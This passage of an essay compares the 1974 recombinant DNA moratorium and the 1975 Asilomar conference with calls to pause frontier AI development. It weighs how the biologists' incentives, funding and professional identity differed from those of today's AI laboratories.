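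In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter titled *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins, and experiments that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They also urged caution with animal DNA in general. They admitted that they had few data on the hazards and that their request would delay worthwhile research.

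Scientists generally observed the moratorium. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume most of the work behind physical and biological barriers, with stricter barriers for experiments that seemed riskier, and to keep deferring the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued rules based on these ideas in 1976.

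Berg, Cohen and Boyer had invented much of their technology and their reputations depended on it, yet they acted before anyone had been hurt. So people who are close to a technology don't necessarily defend every use of it. Their closeness may even have helped, because they understood the hazards before regulators did and their colleagues trusted them.

They had much less to lose by pausing than AI developers do, though. They gave up two categories of experiment for less than a year and could continue the rest of their research. A halt to frontier AI development would stop a company's main business, and MIRI wants the halt to last until people understand far more than they do now.

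Government grants paid for much of the biologists' work, so the main funder could enforce the rules, and researchers who obeyed them did not have to worry much about rivals who ignored them. There was also hardly any industry yet, so none of the signers was being asked to give up shares worth millions. Stanford applied for a patent on the Cohen and Boyer method in November 1974, but Boyer did not co-found the biotechnology company Genentech until 1976.

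The moratorium also left the experts in charge. It gave them a chance to write the rules before politicians did, and a scientist could sign it and still think of himself as a responsible member of his profession. An AI researcher who supports a treaty would be handing the decision to governments, and may have to ally with people who dislike technology in general. The biologists' example is therefore a weak test of the identity pressure Elmore describes.

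Some of the biologists later thought they had been too cautious. James Watson, who signed the letter calling for the moratorium, soon criticized the restrictions, and the National Institutes of Health relaxed them as experiments turned out safer than people had feared. In hindsight, the moratorium therefore did little harm to research, but it also gave researchers an example of restraint that seemed unnecessary.

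AI developers were closest to the biologists' situation before about 2017, when frontier research was much cheaper and OpenAI was still a nonprofit. By the time the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause in 2023, the laboratories had customers, investors and rivals.
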